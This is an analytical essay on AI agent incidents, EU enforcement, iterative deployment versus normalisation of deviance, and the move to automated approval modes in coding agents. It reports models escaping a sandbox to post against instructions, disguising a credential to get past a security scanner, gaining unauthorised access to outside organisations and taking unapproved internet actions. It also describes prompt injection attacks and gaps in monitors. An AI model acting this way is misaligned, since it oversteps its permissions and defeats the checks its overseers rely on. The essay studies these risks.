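These incidents have become the first test of how the EU will enforce the AI Act against frontier companies. On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily weren't sufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report.

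Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. All three topics apply to features as well as models, although neither incident is known to have involved a released feature.

It isn't certain that the Act applies, because lawyers dispute how far it reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If it doesn't cover incidents during internal testing, it would be weakest at the stage where some of the most serious agent incidents have happened. A company could argue that a model still in the laboratory hasn't reached the market, but an agent that escapes during testing can still hack outside organisations.

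*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still studying the companies' answers. Formal investigations could begin as early as this month. In the United States, California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, after 15 states demanded that the evidence be kept.

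### What incident counts can't show

Growing lists of incidents do not necessarily show that agents are becoming more dangerous. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 conversations that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The study found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and reports rose about fivefold over the period.

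The ratio of 698 to 180,000, about 0.4%, doesn't measure how often AI misbehaves, because people share conversations that are funny, alarming or impressive, and almost nobody posts routine work that an agent did correctly. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even if every case had involved ChatGPT, there would be fewer than one per million users. The true rate could still be much higher, because many people don't notice when a model misbehaves, and most who do notice don't post about it.

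The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks in October and cause 100 incidents, then complete 100 million tasks in March and cause 500. The rate has halved, from ten incidents per million tasks to five, but five times as many people have been harmed. The study compared the increase with general discussion of AI misbehaviour, which helps rule out growing public interest as the only cause. Calculating the rate would still require knowing how many tasks agents carried out.

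Comparisons between companies have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards and three from one OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably has more entries because it had described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to use, not because its models misbehave seven times as often.

Better monitoring can make a company look worse. OpenAI found some of its June incidents in August and September, and it has widened its monitoring since the summer. If it finds twice as many incidents next year, its models may be behaving worse, or its monitoring may be catching more. An incident rate would be informative only if OpenAI also published how many agent runs it had checked and how likely its monitoring was to catch a violation.

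Even a reliable incident rate wouldn't explain why incidents happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reports don't contain enough information to explain this, and calls for structured details such as the user's prompts. In the GPT-5.6 deletions, for example, the prompts and permission settings could show whether the model had ignored a clear limit or a user had unknowingly given it access to the whole database.

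## Does early release build safety knowledge or make risk seem normal?

Companies have discovered many of their agents' failures only by putting the agents to work. OpenAI and Anthropic see this as a reason to release systems in steps. Critics worry that a company that keeps finding faults without suffering a disaster will start to treat the faults as normal. The best test of these views is a change in coding agents, which by late 2026 prompted users for permission far less often than a year earlier.

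### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt, as banks can by dropping voice checks before voice copying becomes common. OpenAI had once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, people learn little from weak systems, and a developer should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2.

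In 2024, when Anthropic gave computer use to a model that failed most tasks, it made the related argument that learning from mishaps costs least while the model is weak. Suppose it takes 1,000 mishaps to understand a flaw. If the agent can only fill in forms and a typical mishap costs $20, understanding the flaw costs $20,000. If the agent manages company payments and a typical mishap costs $5,000, the total is $5 million.

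The best recent example comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. They asked it to improve a public benchmark and post the results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another task, the model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

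OpenAI's tests hadn't caught this behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable on its own. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. Several weeks after restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

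This is good evidence that use reveals things tests miss. But the users were a small, monitored group of OpenAI's own staff, so the episode supports starting with a few closely watched users much more than it supports releasing a feature to millions of people.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's March 2025 statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi thought the statement was strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them.

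### What iterative deployment depends on

The policy works only if a company notices harms while it can still repair them, acts on what it learns, and can withdraw the release. These conditions hold for only some features.

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a planted memory may have no visible effect for months. OpenAI took until September to find some of what its agents had done in June.

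Some actions can't be reversed even when the company notices them at once. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A rival's model, Claude Opus 4.7, also built on it. This did no harm because the submission contained only a useful training trick, but a customer list would have been just as hard to take back.

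Companies also differ in how fully they act on warnings. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had made Claude's chat product leak a user's name, home city and employer through the addresses of web pages it opened. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it fixed it. Later that month, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in Word in which hidden instructions copy themselves from one document to the next. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, but no defence yet covered all attacks of this kind.

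Withdrawing a feature gets harder as people come to rely on it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. It took much longer to remove the "full-auto" option from Codex, which let the coding agent work without asking for approval. Software developer Daniel Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) that OpenAI had never officially documented the option, but many people had built it into their scripts. The company first added a warning, then removed the option completely many versions later.

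Finally, the lessons must apply to the next model. OpenAI itself describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### Diane Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had known for years that the seals were faulty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the engineers added heat-resistant putty and made other fixes. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the final launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

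Vaughan spent ten years on the Challenger case and rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly overruled the engineers. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, she found that nobody had broken a rule or knowingly risked lives. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

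In *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (ASA Culture Section, 2018), Vaughan describes this happening at two levels. The people working on the joints came to believe that the risk was acceptable, and a wider "culture of production" reinforced that belief. Their engineering training also contributed. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (University of Chicago Press, 2015) notes that a similar process led to the loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

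Her account implies that an AI company can't refute a charge of normalisation by showing that it followed its own procedures, because NASA's procedures had come to allow the danger.

The shuttle's record also shows how little a run of successes can prove. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it rule out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/24)), by the method used earlier for the tests of dots. That limit assumes similar conditions on every flight, but the 25th launch was unusually cold.

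### From rockets to agents

Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the 2023 plugin attack, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay quoted at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable and let the model take actions with real consequences, even though the output is unpredictable and an attacker may be influencing it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time they relax or drop human checks, reasoning that "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

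*Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who writes that no existing agent is secure against prompt injection and that most developers are "just pretending" the problem isn't there.

Users can get used to risk too. Programmers call running a coding agent without approvals "YOLO mode". Willison (2025) admits that he does this all the time despite knowing the dangers. It hasn't harmed him yet, he writes, "and that's the problem". He also predicted that 2026 would bring a Challenger-like security disaster involving coding agents. That prediction hasn't clearly come true, since 2026's best-known agent incidents mostly involved models that companies were training or testing.

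The comparison with NASA is imperfect because the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the Challenger disaster, while popular agents perform millions of actions a day. An AI company can therefore measure common failures fairly well, but not rare ones, and it can't predict attacks that nobody has invented. AI companies also replace their models every few months. A new model may fix an old fault, but it makes the old model's good record less relevant.

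### How competition can lower the standard

Normalisation can also happen across an industry. Suppose two companies take turns launching agents, and each accepts 20% more risk than its rival's latest product carries. Each can honestly call its own increase modest. After ten launches, the risk is about six times what it was at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), though neither company decided to accept a sixfold increase.

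Company rules leave room for this, since OpenAI's marginal-risk clause and Anthropic's weaker commitment to pause both take account of what competitors do.

The launches show competition improving automatic defences while reducing human oversight. OpenAI launched Operator with more protection against prompt injection than Anthropic had given computer use, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, was soon relying on developers to supervise its agent. In 2026, within about a month of each other, both companies introduced ways for coding agents to work with fewer human approvals. When Anthropic made this mode the default, it advertised that attacks succeeded less often against its version than against OpenAI's.

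### What each view predicts

If early release is teaching companies about safety, we would expect attacks to succeed less often, useful safeguards to carry over to new products, and past failures to stop some launches. If it is making risk seem normal, we would expect companies to release products with known flaws more widely, ask users for fewer confirmations, relax their rules and spend less time on reviews.

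| Prediction | View | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed less often | Learning | True of Anthropic's browser agent; outsiders still find new methods |
| Safeguards carry over | Learning | Partly: dots still need approval for purchases, but they learn about their users, while ChatGPT agent launched without memory |
| Past failures stop launches | Learning | Probably in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra |
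| Known flaws in wider releases | Normalisation | True of dots and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Fewer confirmations | Normalisation | True of coding agents and most Claude apps |
| Looser rules | Normalisation | Mixed: Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause; OpenAI made bad behaviour a reason to block a launch |
| Shorter reviews | Normalisation | True of o3, according to testers; GPT-5.3-Codex got thousands of hours of red-teaming |

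The fall in attack success rates seems real. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks the companies' training has made prompt injection much harder, though he still wouldn't let an agent do anything irreversible if an injection could trigger it.

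The link between past failures and stopped launches is less certain. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made deception one of the behaviour problems that could block a release. Less than a year and a half later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. This is consistent with OpenAI having learned from the update, but outsiders can't tell whether that lesson led it to shelve Astra.

A company might have its agent ask users for confirmation less often because the agent has become safer, or because nobody worries about the risk any more, so the change is consistent with both views. How the company made the change is therefore more informative than the change itself.

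### Fewer requests for permission

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator asks before purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects |
| December 2025 | Most coding agents still ask before almost every action by default |
| March 2026 | Anthropic previews auto mode, in which software approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code |
| April 2026 | OpenAI adds a similar option, Auto-review, to Codex |
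| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October 2026 | Auto mode starts to become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans |

Users gave agents more freedom before the companies did. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported by Blockchain News, new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which isn't simple complacency. Anthropic concluded that people were giving models less freedom than the models could handle (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by the Greek Courier).

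Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview. It called the existing default, which required user approval for every file change and shell command, "purposefully conservative".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of permission requests, so the requests offered less protection than they seemed to. But auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who checked every action carefully.

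Auto mode became the default less than five months later. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through their coding work, a research firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

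In this test, a person added little as a second check on auto mode. People caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may be due to their using the two modes for different kinds of work.

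By then, many users had already weakened the old safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's standard of comparison also changed. In March it compared auto mode with both careless and careful users, and in August it asked whether the mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where repeated practice became the new measure of acceptable risk. Unlike NASA, Anthropic measured how badly the old safeguard worked and replaced it with one that did better in the company's tests.

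Anthropic also changed its advice. The original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How strong was the evidence for the new default?

Anthropic paid two outside groups to attack auto mode before the change. The British safety company Apollo Research found weaknesses, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the software. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of all attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic clearly learned from this testing, and did so before the wider release.

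The other group, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4%. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older Claude model.

Two weeks after the default changed, Willison reported that Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that he said worked in 80% of a small number of runs. The model never followed an attacker's instructions, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection, and a perfect score on injection tests wouldn't have ruled it out. Willison agrees with Anthropic that auto mode is better than asking people to approve endless requests, but wants more independent confirmation of the security claims.

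OpenAI's evidence for its own version is similar. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped and 99.3% of prompt injections of three serious kinds, but red-teamers still found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security and wouldn't reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions. They hope that agents will have the same permissions as employees in the "far future", which they write in a footnote may begin in late 2026.

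OpenAI has kept or tightened some limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that, on a user's own computer, Codex still has no network access by default and can change files only in the current workspace. Besides removing full-auto, OpenAI fixed the sandbox on Linux and Windows so that it blocks forbidden locations, according to Vaughan. We wouldn't expect these decisions if safeguards were generally getting weaker.

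### Was Anthropic right to release computer use early?

In 2024, Anthropic argued that it should start dealing with the problems of computer use while its models still needed only Level 2 safeguards. About seven months later, in May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

The head start had not yet produced a good defence. Three months later, nearly a quarter of test attacks on Anthropic's browser agent still succeeded without new safeguards. The defences improved greatly later, once the stakes had risen. Attackers had also used Claude Code for spying in September 2025, which showed that people could misuse a released agent to do serious harm.

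Anthropic also didn't need a public release to discover prompt injection, which people had known about for at least a year and a half. The release may have given the company more realistic examples and a stronger reason to work on the problem. If it had waited and first given computer use to Opus 4, its defences might have been even less developed in 2025. But it could have started the same research in 2024 with its own staff and paid attackers. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore a better argument for starting the research early than for starting the public beta early.

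### Replies to the charge of normalisation

Better safety can justify wider permission. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* makes this argument for auto mode, describing it as "not entirely safe" but much safer than switching off the checks. Many people were already approving requests without thinking, so a critic who wants the old default back has to explain how it would protect them.

Giving agents more permission can also lead people to use them more, which offsets some of the safety gain. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of dangerous commands got through with human review and 11% with auto mode, about an eighth as many. If people then gave their agents eight times as much work, with the same share of dangerous commands, total harm would be roughly the same as before. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which would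 leave most of the benefit intact, but an agent that works all night could increase use far more.

A company can also learn about safety and get used to risk at the same time. People tend to improve what they measure, so a company could get much better at stopping malicious emails while growing used to agents that edit the wrong document. OpenAI recorded no successful email attacks on dots, but launched the product even though dots overstepped in about a fifth of the longer test episodes.

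Companies also reply that holding back would leave the market to less careful rivals. Meta's Muse reached the public three weeks before dots, so people would have had an always-on agent whatever OpenAI did. If cautious companies stay out, their safeguards protect nobody. This argument supports releasing some version of a product, but it doesn't establish what failure rate is acceptable. It also becomes circular if every company considers the others careless.

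### Fixed criteria, outside approval and isolation

Companies could instead set launch criteria in advance. Suppose Anthropic had promised in March that auto mode would become the default only if it missed at most 10% of dangerous commands. The 11% miss rate in the August experiment would have delayed the change, though a 15% limit would have allowed it. Either limit might seem reasonable, but Anthropic would have had to choose one before seeing the result.

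Fixed criteria have drawbacks. A company may train its product to pass the chosen test without making it safer in general. Testing it with attacks the developers haven't seen would help prevent this. The test may also become outdated, and OpenAI argues that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". To address this, the company could state in advance which failures after launch would make it restrict the product again.

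Some critics want an outside body to approve releases, as the MONITOR Act would require for advanced models. Outsiders are less likely to share a product team's belief that a familiar flaw is acceptable, although an inspector who works with the same company for years might come to share it. Approval also delays improvements. If auto mode is safer than an inattentive user, a three-month wait would leave many people with the worse safeguard.

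An outside body would also need to test agents realistically without putting others at risk. Willison reports that Britain's AI Security Institute failed to do this in July 2026. It gave agents internet access on purpose and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. Across 122 test attempts, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet 19 times, sometimes against real people and organisations. The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

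Rehberger and Willison prefer to limit what an agent can reach. They recommend running it in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and no passwords or private files. This protects the user even if the model makes a bad decision. But Anthropic points out that isolation takes a lot of upkeep, because each new ability needs its own settings and many tasks need access to things outside the environment.

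Judging by OpenAI's figures, isolation could still cover most coding work. In an example based on its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 each needed a decision, and a person making all 720 would probably soon start clicking "approve" without reading.
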